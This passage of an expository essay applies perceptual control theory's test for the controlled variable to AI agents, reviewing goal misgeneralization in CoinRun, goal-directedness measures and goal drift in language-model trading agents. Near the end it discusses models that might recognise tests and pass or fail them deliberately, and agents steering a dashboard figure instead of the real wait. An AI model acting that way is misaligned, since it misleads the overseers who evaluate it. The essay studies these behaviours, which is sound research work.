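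In 1988 Powers gave three reasons for believing in an outside world. First, people have to discover by trial which actions will change a perception, and what they discover stays true. Second, they have to keep adjusting their actions to hold a perception steady, which suggests that something else is acting on it. A driver who can't feel a crosswind can infer it from the angle at which he is holding the wheel. Third, people sometimes find that they were wrong. Powers thought that losing the ability to detect mistakes would be the real reason to despair of knowing anything.

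The lamp can distort an experimenter's reading just as it distorted the thermostat's. If her thermometer hangs beside the thermostat, it reads a steady 20 degrees, and she wrongly concludes that the thermostat controls the room's temperature. A second thermometer across the room reveals the error. She has access to the temperature only through instruments, but when their readings disagree she can investigate why. Constructivists can accept this procedure. *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors* describes scientific models as measurements plus predictive calculations, which assume no knowledge of an objective reality. Someone who refuses to speak of reality can still run the test, and would still have to reject the room's temperature as the controlled variable.

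The concession barely weakens the claim that the test can discover a goal, because it applies equally to every measurement in physics. It does weaken the stronger claim that the test reveals what the organism's world is like. Powers held that the strength of a raw sensory signal depends on several physical quantities at once and represents none of them alone. Even the thermostat's metal strip responds to the air, the lamp's radiation and heat from the wall behind it, and "the temperature of the sensor" is a physicist's convenient summary of their joint effect. The summary works well for a thermostat because physicists designed the strip to fit it, but nobody designed the senses of a bee or a rat to fit a quantity people had already named.

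## Game-playing agents that learned an unintended goal

Engineers decide what a thermostat senses and what it keeps constant, but they decide neither directly when they train a neural network to play a video game. They choose a reward, which is a number the game gives for certain events, and a training procedure adjusts the network until it collects a lot of reward. This method, called reinforcement learning, can produce a skilled player whose goal nobody knows.

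### How the theory reached AI-safety researchers

Researchers interested in this problem learned about perceptual control theory through blog posts. The AI Alignment Forum, a website about making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, has a wiki entry on the theory, last updated in December 2020. It points to posts by Kennaway, an introduction by the writer Vaniver, and reviews by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander compared the theory with the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds roughly that brains act to make their predictions come true. The two are similar. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a creature that predicts a body temperature of 37°C, finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Powers would explain the coat the same way, but with a reference value instead of a prediction.

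The wiki's editors say it is unclear whether the theory is valid. They object that the theory hardly limits what kinds of mind could be built from it and, like Wilson, that it has no account of information. Their entry doesn't mention the test.

Experiments that apply the test by name to a trained system are hard to find, and may not exist. Gulrez and Mansell (2021), in *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games*, used perceptual control theory to build a player that needed no training. They programmed it to compare perceptual signals with reference signals, so it had no hidden goal to discover. *Ensoul* (2023), a proposal for low-power intelligent systems, describes the test as the same procedure for natural and artificial systems. It adds that the test finds what a system controls during one task, but not what else the system could control or what would make it switch to controlling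 something else. By then, AI researchers had run a very similar experiment under another name.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a randomly generated level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level.

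The trained agent reliably reached the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random places and let the agent play without further training. It generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

Counting coins is a misleading way to measure this behavior, because an agent running to the right will hit many of them by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, while a crude player that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 percent. With so many levels the difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't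 show that the coin attracted the trained agent, because that agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava. Individual levels are more informative. In one, the agent had missed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind the agent.

### Three candidates for the goal

In the training levels, the agent could have been controlling its distance from the coin, its distance from the end wall, or its movement to the right. These candidates coincided because moving right brought the agent to both the coin and the wall, much as a lane of constant width makes the candidates coincide for a driver. Moving the coin separates the first candidate from the other two. Langosco and colleagues separated those two by making the end wall permeable.

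| Candidates | Disturbance that separates them | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin, or reach the wall | Put the coin partway along the level | Generally ignored the coin and went on to the end |
| Reach the wall, or keep moving right | Let the agent pass through the wall | Went through and kept going, 114 times out of 114 |
| Reach the coin, or keep moving right | Leave the coin behind the agent | Kept jumping against the right-hand wall |

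The first two candidates fail. The third, "keep moving right", survives, but it is the vaguest, and it may describe only what the agent does, not a variable it controls. The agent adjusted its jumps to the obstacles while its progress continued, which suggests control, but nobody disturbed the progress itself. A level whose only route to the end began with a detour to the left would do that. An agent controlling how far right it gets should take the detour, and one that merely presses "right" when the way looks clear should get stuck, although an agent could also get stuck through lack of skill. A headwind would be a poor disturbance, because an agent already running at full speed couldn't speed up to cancel it.

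Looking inside the network would have suggested a different goal. The network has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. When the end wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor carried on through it. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimate would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

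### Other mazes, other proxies

Langosco and colleagues built three more games in which an unintended goal could earn as much reward as the intended one, or nearly as much. In the first, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In the second, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it was following color more than shape.

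The third game gave a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The agent trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. A system that controls what it perceives could easily make this mistake, because the displayed keys look like the ones it can collect.

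Later researchers have mostly tried to prevent such results by separating the candidate goals during training. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level later pursued coins wherever they were. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm to produce two candidate rewards from unrewarded test levels, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. After a person chose between them, further training raised the agent's success to 71.70 percent, compared with 65.42 percent for an agent that pursued the average of both.

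These remedies require a person to know, or an algorithm to discover, where the candidate goals lead to different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing the training levels automatically can also help. The method trains the agent on levels with high regret, which is the best reward available in a level minus the reward the agent gets. A level with the coin in an unusual place has a regret of 10 if the agent misses it. A level with an unreachable coin has a regret of zero, because no agent could do better. Choosing levels by low reward alone would treat these two levels as equally useful, and the paper shows that this simpler rule can still leave an agent with the wrong goal.

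In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether the unintended goal is predictable. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second object. They placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, testing all 276 pairs of 24 objects 100 times each. For example, a maze with a red ring and a black cross tests whether an agent trained on red crosses goes to red things or to crosses.

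The agent's choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess rating, meant to predict how often the agent would prefer it to another object. If the agent prefers A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C 73 percent of the time, the scores predict that it will prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of the result with the gem, so neither study provides a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

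Agents trained on one object and then another still favored features of the first, even when the second stage of training did not reward those features. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. An experimenter who drew candidates only from an agent's most recent training would therefore miss some of what it pursues. Brown and Young built a model with a few adjustable parameters that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model could suggest candidates to test, but so far it covers only small mazes.

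### Whether a system would adapt

Other researchers have tried to define agents and goals mathematically by how a system responds to intervention. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

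Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30.

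The experimenter can now move the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, or make the ice worse, so that the mouse goes where it chose with probability only 0.25. The mouse gets enough trials to learn about each change. Either change makes left the better choice for getting cheese. The table gives the best choice for mice with three different goals.

| What the mouse is after | Original world | Cheese usually on the left | Ice usually reverses the choice |
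|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese | Right | Left | Left |
| The right-hand square | Right | Right | Left |
| Choosing right, whatever follows | Right | Right | Right |

The three mice behave identically in the original world, but the two changes tell them apart. The mice correspond closely to the three candidates in CoinRun, where moving the coin and opening the wall told the candidates apart. The third mouse adapts to neither change, so these experiments give no reason to call it an agent.

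This definition treats thermostats differently than Powers's theory does. Kenton and colleagues consider a heater altered so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat won't adapt to the change, so it isn't an agent on its own. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say a trained network whose settings no longer change is not generally an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

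The two accounts disagree because their tests involve changing different things. In the test for the controlled variable, the experimenter adds a disturbance without changing the link between action and variable, and the thermostat passes. Kenton and colleagues change the link. Powers and Marken also changed it when they reversed the link between handle and cursor in their tracking experiment. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the person adapted and Powers and Marken's first model did not, though both controlled the cursor before the reversal.

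Langosco and colleagues made both kinds of change. When they moved the coin after training, the agent did not pursue it, but when they moved it in some levels during training, the resulting agent did. The coin was therefore a goal of the training process but not of the agent it first produced, much as a warm room was a goal of the thermostat's owner but not of the thermostat.

### Scoring a proposed goal

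Dennett's idea that a goal is whatever usefully predicts behavior also has a mathematical version. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how well a proposed goal predicts a system's choices. They express the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Many levels of skill are compatible with one goal, so they construct a model for each level that achieves that much utility and is otherwise as random as possible. The score belongs to the model that predicts best:

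score = average of [ln(probability the model gave the actual choice) − ln(1/number of options)]

In their example, another mouse can see whether the cheese is to the left or the right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and random guessing between two options gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the score measures how well the cheese explains the choice, not whether the mouse likes cheese.

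CoinRun shows why the choice of situations matters to the score. Suppose the agent always heads right, and we score only whether it heads left or right. In training levels, the coin and the end of the level are both to the right, so both goals score 0.69. If the experimenter moves the coin to the left in half the levels, the end of the level still scores 0.69, but the coin scores 0 because it predicts the agent's direction no better than guessing.

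MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the situations the system usually encounters. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from ones that only happen to predict the system's behavior well, but leave this for future work. They also warn that the score depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. Any system that acts predictably gets a maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs, and a system pursuing something the experimenter didn't measure may score misleadingly low.

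A goal that is easy to satisfy also gets a low score. In a grid world where an agent had to reach a marked region, enlarging the region lowered the score of agents that played perfectly, because many other ways of moving would have succeeded. Tucker's classroom demonstration had a related problem, since it was hard to tell that anyone was controlling a knot that could be anywhere in a large circle.

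*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes this definition on conceptual and technical grounds, also finds difficulties with looking for goals inside a network, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The dependence on chosen variables supports part of that argument and is a good reason not to treat a single score as the amount of purpose in a system. But comparing two stated goals is less arbitrary, because once the experimenter has described the coin and the end of the level, only the agent's behavior determines which goal predicts it better.

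### When experiments can identify a goal

Under some conditions, an experimenter can be sure of finding an agent's goal. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied how to infer from an agent's behavior the reward it is maximizing. They separated two kinds of ambiguity. In the first, two rewards would produce the same behavior in every possible environment. For example, an agent that values four places at 1, 2, 3 and 4 will act just as it would if it valued them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it doesn't matter much because only the units differ.

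The second kind arises because the experimenter has tried too few environments. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y on the way. Rearranging the walls can show that y is rewarding too. In another maze, the agent might choose y when y is four steps away and x is eleven. If each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 20 percent, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of what x is worth.

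Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can build any environment can remove the second kind of ambiguity to any desired precision. The experimenter lets the agent choose between pairs of places, keeps the ones it chooses and repeats until only the best remains. Keeping the rejected places instead finds the worst. The worst place gets the value 0 and the best gets 1. The experimenter finds the value of each other place by offering the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst places.

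Say the true value of one place is 0.3. The agent will prefer a 50 percent chance of the best place, worth 0.5, but will refuse a 25 percent chance, worth 0.25. It will accept a 37.5 percent chance, so the value lies between 0.25 and 0.375. Each further choice halves the range. The experimenter can run this search for all the places at once, so about 21 experiments are enough to find every value on a grid of 100 squares to within 0.01. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares and of the precision required.

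The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The experimenter knows all the states the agent can be in, and the agent's reward depends only on them.
- The experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state.
- The agent always acts optimally for its reward, including in each new environment, and the reward stays the same throughout.
- The agent's reward is not the same everywhere, since an indifferent agent could do anything.
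- The experimenter can make any action lead to any state with any probability.

A CoinRun agent satisfies few of these conditions. It learned from pictures of one kind of game, so it would probably blunder in a game where "jump" moved the player to a random place, and an experimenter could mistake the blunders for a preference. Amin and Singh also considered experimenters who can only choose from a limited set of environments, such as mazes with movable walls. In their simulations, where the largest reward was 10, the best method that used a single maze still misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. They proved that choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible is close to the best strategy, though it can't reveal differences that wouldn't show up in any available maze.

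The theorem has an advantage over the test for the controlled variable, because the experimenter doesn't have to guess the goal in advance. But the list of states limits which goals the experimenter can find, much as the list of candidates does in the test. If the states include the player's position but not the coin's, no sequence of experiments on them can identify the coin as the goal.

### Finding a world model instead

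Richens and Everitt proved a result in the opposite direction in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They assume that the experimenter already knows the agent's goal, and they recover its model of what causes what. Levine explains the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments for a patient. A hidden condition determines which treatment works. The experimenter sets the probability of that condition, tells the agent what it is, and watches for the probability at which the agent switches treatments.

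Suppose treatment A works only when the condition is present and treatment B only when it is absent. If the agent switches to A once the probability of the condition passes 0.4, the two treatments must look equally good to it at 0.4. So 0.4 times A's cure rate equals 0.6 times B's, and the agent's choices imply that A is 1.5 times as effective in the patients it suits. Further interventions give more equations of this kind. By the theorem, if an agent does nearly as well as possible under a large enough family of interventions, its choices determine an approximately correct causal model of everything that affects its success. The model becomes more accurate as the agent's regret gets smaller.

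In this theorem the agent's decision doesn't alter the variables that determine its success, so there is no feedback loop of the kind Powers described. A follow-up by Richens, Everitt and Abel covers agents that pursue goals over many steps. The result also doesn't show that the agent contains a separate model that someone could find by looking inside. Levine points out that a thermostat wouldn't qualify, because it can't adapt to being wired to an air conditioner.

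Amin and Singh's theorem is about finding an agent's goal, and it assumes that the agent understands every environment well enough to act optimally. Richens and Everitt's theorem is about finding the agent's model of its environment, and it assumes that the goal is known. Levine notes that without further assumptions behavior alone can't reveal both, because the same actions fit many combinations of a goal and a model. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin may have had the goal of moving right, or it may have had the goal of reaching coins but been unable to recognize one that was not in its usual place, as Langosco and colleagues suggest might happen.

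## Language-model agents and how their goals could be tested by disturbance

The CoinRun agent learned its goal from rewards alone, because nobody could tell it what to do. A language model, a network trained to continue text, can take instructions in words. It becomes an agent when a program describes a situation to it, then repeatedly carries out the action it writes and describes the result. An experimenter can write the goal into the prompt, the text the model receives. But the agent may pursue a slightly different goal, or one it picked up in training, so the experimenter still has to find out what it controls.

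### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on mazes drawn in text characters. Letters marked the agent and the goal, and other symbols marked walls and open squares. The researchers told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Before each move, it received the whole current maze, reasoned briefly, and answered up, down, left or right.

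The mazes were 7 to 15 squares wide, with six densities of wall, from open floor to a maze with no alternative routes. The model attempted each of 300 mazes ten times, and a run failed if it took more than one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route. The model chose a best possible move 97 percent of the time in the smallest mazes and 79 percent in the largest. It did so 100 percent of the time on open floor and 67 percent among the densest walls.

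The researchers then changed the mazes without making them harder. They mirrored them, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows with columns, or swapped the start and the goal. An agent that had learned to head for one corner, like the mouse that ignored the moved cheese, would do worse on some of these. The model's scores did not change significantly over 300 pairs of mazes, so it was probably heading for the goal wherever it was, although the test could have missed a small bias.

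These changes came between runs, whereas the test for the controlled variable calls for a disturbance during a run. That would be easy to add, because the model gets a new drawing of the maze before each move. The experimenter could put the agent back three squares, or move the goal, and see whether the agent's next moves correct for the change.

Other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, the model still reached the goal in 99 percent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 percent, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and a key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. An even choice would give 50 percent, but the study doesn't report how often the model took the same route without a key there,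 so part of the preference may be for the route.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training texts that keys bring progress in games. Its attraction to the key could also have come from their prompt, which explained how keys and doors work, stressed that the agent must pick up a key before it can open a door, and showed an example maze containing both. Repeating the doorless maze with a prompt that calls the key an ornament would help to distinguish the two explanations.

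### Looking for the goal inside the model

The researchers also examined the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes a prompt. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from the activations what each square of the maze contained. It was right for about 70 percent of squares. Its estimates of where the agent and the goal were located were less than two squares off on average, even in the largest mazes. The model therefore seems to encode an approximate map of the maze.

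A blurred map might explain some of the model's mistakes, because a move that is wrong in the real maze could be right on the map. In the largest mazes, 21 percent of the moves were wrong, and 60 percent of those were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than from a lack of direction toward the goal.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61 percent were right in the real maze, so in these mazes neither the decoded map nor the real maze accounts for the model's choices better than the other. Any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by luck. A fairer comparison would use maps blurred at random by the same amount. The researchers also counted a move as right if it suited any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal. This raised the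 scores, but adding positions can never reduce the number of moves that count as right.

Even a perfect probe for the goal's position would not have found the goal in Powers's sense, because a model told to avoid the marked square would also need to know where it was. The probe reads something like a perceptual signal, and the reference value would be whatever makes the model approach the square instead of avoiding it. Recordings from mouse brains had the same limitation.

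To check whether the activations drive the moves, Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. Copying a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Copying all the layers changed it every time, but this is nearly the same as showing the model the other maze. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link.

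### Ability and effort

An agent that misses its goal may lack the ability to reach it, as the bee that never managed to land in the wind may have done. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has toward a goal it has been given:

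goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked with an instrument that made random errors of about 10 percent. Suppose blocks picked at random give a tower of 15 centimeters, and the model measures well enough to reach 17 but reaches only 16.5. Its goal-directedness is then the 1.5 centimeters it gained over random choice divided by the 2 it could have gained, or 0.75.

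The researchers estimated each model's skill at measuring by giving it a task that involved only measuring. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building without doing so.

Another task included real disturbances. The model had to build two towers of nearly equal height, but a random action replaced one in five of its own, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes but still scored close to full goal-directedness, because they built about as well as when building was the whole task. GPT-4o built almost perfectly when it only had to build, but much worse in the larger task.

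Everitt and colleagues also made a tower of 15 blocks collapse partway through and recorded whether the model rebuilt it. The models that persisted were mostly those that scored high on the other tasks. Persistence can be misleading, though, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement. An experimenter could check for this by replacing the instrument with one that gives exactly the same reading every time. A model whose goal is an accurate height should soon stop measuring, while a stuck one would continue.

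A model with a low score may still have a goal. Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may also train models to keep answers short and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those other goals effectively.

### Goals that change over a long run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its instructions as a task goes on. They had language models manage a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. They then used news articles and emails to push the agent toward the other goal, without instructing it to change.

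The drift score compares the agent's behavior under pressure with its behavior in a run without pressure. If it puts 80 percent of its money into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, the score is 0.2. With a plainly worded instruction to maximize profits, four models ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and the two more capable models drifted most. With the emissions goal, the scores were between 0.25 and 0.37. A more emphatic instruction reduced the drift in every case.

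These messages try to change the agent's reference value, so they are not disturbances in Powers's sense. They are like a passenger arguing for a different destination, whereas a disturbance is like a gust of wind that pushes the car off course. The drift scores therefore mostly show how firmly the agent keeps its reference value, and are weak evidence of how well it would control a variable. The most effective messages appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, qualities that developers train into these models, so the agent may have been weighing a goal from the prompt against goals from training.

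The agent's own past actions can also change its goal. In other runs, the researchers told it to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. Most models returned less completely the longer they had spent on profits, and failing to sell old stocks was a more common error than buying unsuitable new ones. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, the agent drifted much less. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agent copies the pattern of its earlier behavior, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

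Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models, which hardly drifted over 30 steps of pressure. They then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had each model take over from it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the instructed goal.

Another of their experiments changed the instructed goal, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes its target temperature. After the agent had spent 15 steps maximizing profits, the researchers rewrote the original instruction to ask for low emissions but left the record of its actions unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profits, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. In the models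 that didn't switch, the record of past actions influenced the goal more than the instruction did.

Some apparent drift came from models interpreting the instruction differently than intended. In one condition, most models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmentally friendly ones they already held. When Menon and colleagues compared prompts, GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once the prompt explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including money already invested.

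Menon and colleagues' emergency-room task comes closer to tracking. At each step, one to four patients arrive and up to four leave to see a doctor, and the agent has to keep insured patients at the front of the queue. Messages and deaths in the queue create pressure to put the sickest first. The drift score is the number of patient pairs in the wrong order divided by the maximum possible. With two insured patients and one uninsured, the score is 0 if the uninsured patient is last, 0.5 in the middle and 1 in front.

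New patients disturb the order of the queue, so the agent has to keep restoring it. If nobody sorted the queue and patients arrived in random order, the score would average about 0.5, and an agent that held it near 0 would be controlling the order. An agent that moves the sickest patients forward may be acting on values from its training, and most people would want it to do so. Menon and colleagues ran only five versions of each experiment here, and found that the effect of taking over from a drifting agent depended strongly on the setting.

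### Vague goals and rival agents

In these experiments the researchers had two clear goals to compare. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Rajcic and Søgaard, argues that goals are rarely so clear. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, cheese right now, or relief from hunger. An observer can keep adding conditions forever, and each one makes a slightly different goal. It may also be unclear what satisfies a goal. If the goal is to obtain cheese, legally owning some might count.

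The same problem arises with the enlarged goal region in MacDermott and colleagues' grid world. The best player still headed for the same few squares, so its behavior fit both the goal of reaching those squares and the goal of reaching the region.

The test for the controlled variable can deal with such pairs one at a time. Walling off the nearest squares would show whether the player accepts the others, and putting cream cheese in the maze would show whether the mouse wants only one kind of cheese. No series of experiments would describe a goal completely, but an experimenter needs only the distinctions that matter for some purpose. A company that runs a trading agent has to know whether "maximize profits" includes selling old stocks, but not whether the agent thinks in dollars or euros.

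The problem is harder with several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the cheese, each able to see the other's moves. A mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing, or might have a poor sense of smell. Calculating each mouse's best strategy requires assumptions about what it believes the other will do, and quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of choices grows. This undermines measures that compare an agent with the best possible player. The test doesn't require knowing the best strategy, because the experimenter can replace one mouse with a programmed one, as with the mechanical robber that would improve Bell's rat experiment. But an agent that bluffs only when it thinks its rival is clever might not bluff against a program.

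Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about looking inside a network rest partly on an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then tried to tell which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and did no better than chance. Arghal and colleagues had more success with activations, but they decoded the goal's position, not the pursuit of it.

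Defenders of these measures can reply that the measures are useful even if goals are hard to define. Rajcic and Søgaard largely agree, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions hold. They recommend putting agents in realistic simulations and watching how their behavior develops under different constraints. If an experimenter chose the constraints to distinguish between possible goals, this would be close to the test for the controlled variable.

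### How these agents differ from a person tracking a target

A maze run, unlike a tracking run, ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the experimenter must interfere before then, as with the salmon, or give the agent something to maintain. For example, telling the agent to stay beside a moving goal would turn the maze into a tracking task.

A language-model agent can overcorrect because it observes and acts in turns, whereas a driver does both continuously. Suppose an agent wants the wait in a queue to be five minutes, sees that it is eight, and knows that each extra clerk cuts it by one minute. It calls three clerks. At the next step they have not arrived and the wait is still eight minutes, so it calls three more. When all six are working, the wait is two minutes. Someone who measured only how much the wait fluctuated might conclude that the agent was not controlling it.

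The reference value can come from the prompt, from training or from the record of earlier actions. The experimenter can change one of these at a time, as Menon and colleagues did when they rewrote the instruction. If the agent's behavior changes with the instruction, the instruction supplied the goal, though the agent's tendency to follow instructions still came from training. Following the instruction would then be an upper loop that sets the reference value for a lower one, as in the circling of the knot. A preference that persists through every change of instruction probably comes from training.

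A language model, unlike a thermostat, might recognize that a disturbance is part of an experiment. Its training texts can include descriptions of experiments, and an imaginary company or a suspiciously regular disturbance could reveal the test. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with other goals could follow its instructions during a test, or fail the test on purpose, if doing so served those goals. They also say that the evidence for this kind of deliberate deception is limited, often anecdotal and hard to interpret without proper controls.

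The experimenter can look for a goal one level up, as with a coin player who keeps changing the pattern. The agent's higher goal might be to do well whenever a test seems to be under way. To check this, the experimenter could run the same task once with obvious signs of a test and once disguised as ordinary work. If the agent controls different variables in the two versions, the signs affect what it controls. If it controls the same variable in both, it may have ignored the signs or seen through the disguise.

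### An invented test with a queue and a dashboard

In a hypothetical experiment, an experimenter tells an agent to keep the waiting time in a simulated queue at five minutes. The agent reads the waiting time from a dashboard and can add or remove clerks. Customers arrive irregularly, which disturbs the true wait. The experimenter also adds a changing error to the dashboard, so the displayed wait and the true wait move partly independently, as the temperatures of the sensor and the room did when a lamp stood beside the thermostat.

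With the number of clerks fixed, each of the two quantities has a variance of 16, which means that it typically strays four minutes from its average. With the agent at work, the variance of the true wait falls to 12 and that of the dashboard figure to 0.8. The stability factors are

true wait: 1 − 12/16 = 0.25

dashboard figure: 1 − 0.8/16 = 0.95

The agent is controlling the figure. The table compares this result with what other agents would produce, assuming that they all have a loop gain of about 3.5, that adding a clerk lowers both quantities equally, and that the two disturbances have a correlation of 0.55. The comparison allows negative waits, which are impossible.

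| What the agent controls | Variance of true wait | Stability | Variance of figure | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clerks fixed) | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Dashboard figure | 12 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| True wait | 0.8 | 0.95 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two | 4.2 | 0.74 | 4.2 | 0.74 |

The true wait has a factor of 0.25 only because the two disturbances are correlated, not because the agent weakly controls it. If the disturbances were independent, an agent controlling the figure would raise the variance of the true wait to 25.6, which is worse than having no agent, and the stability factor would be −0.60. The experimenter should therefore make the disturbances as independent as possible. An agent that controlled the average of the two quantities would be easy to overlook, because neither quantity's factor would be close to 1. The average would have a factor of 0.95, but the experimenter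 would have to think of calculating it.

The run with a fixed number of clerks is an essential control because some customers leave when a queue is long, so the wait partly corrects itself even without the agent, like the ball in the bowl. A simulation can replay the same arrivals with and without the agent, which is impossible with a real queue. Cipresso points out that studying one individual over many trials assumes that the individual stays the same between them. This is less of a problem with a language model, which can start every run from the same state if the experimenter clears the record of earlier runs.

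The experimenter also has to block the sensor. If the dashboard freezes at five minutes, an agent that controls the displayed wait has no reason to act, and the true wait should fluctuate about as much as it did with a fixed number of clerks. If the figure disappears, the agent may look for another source, such as a log of customers' arrival and service times.

The log helps with the most important ambiguity in the experiment. An agent that wants customers to wait five minutes and trusts a faulty dashboard will produce the same numbers as one that cares only about the dashboard. If the agent starts to steer by the log, it was using the dashboard to measure the real wait. If it has read the log and still keeps the dashboard figure at five, that figure is a better candidate for its goal. But it may also have failed to understand the log. The experimenter can check this, as the method of Everitt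 and colleagues suggests, by asking the same model to calculate the waiting time from the log as a separate task.

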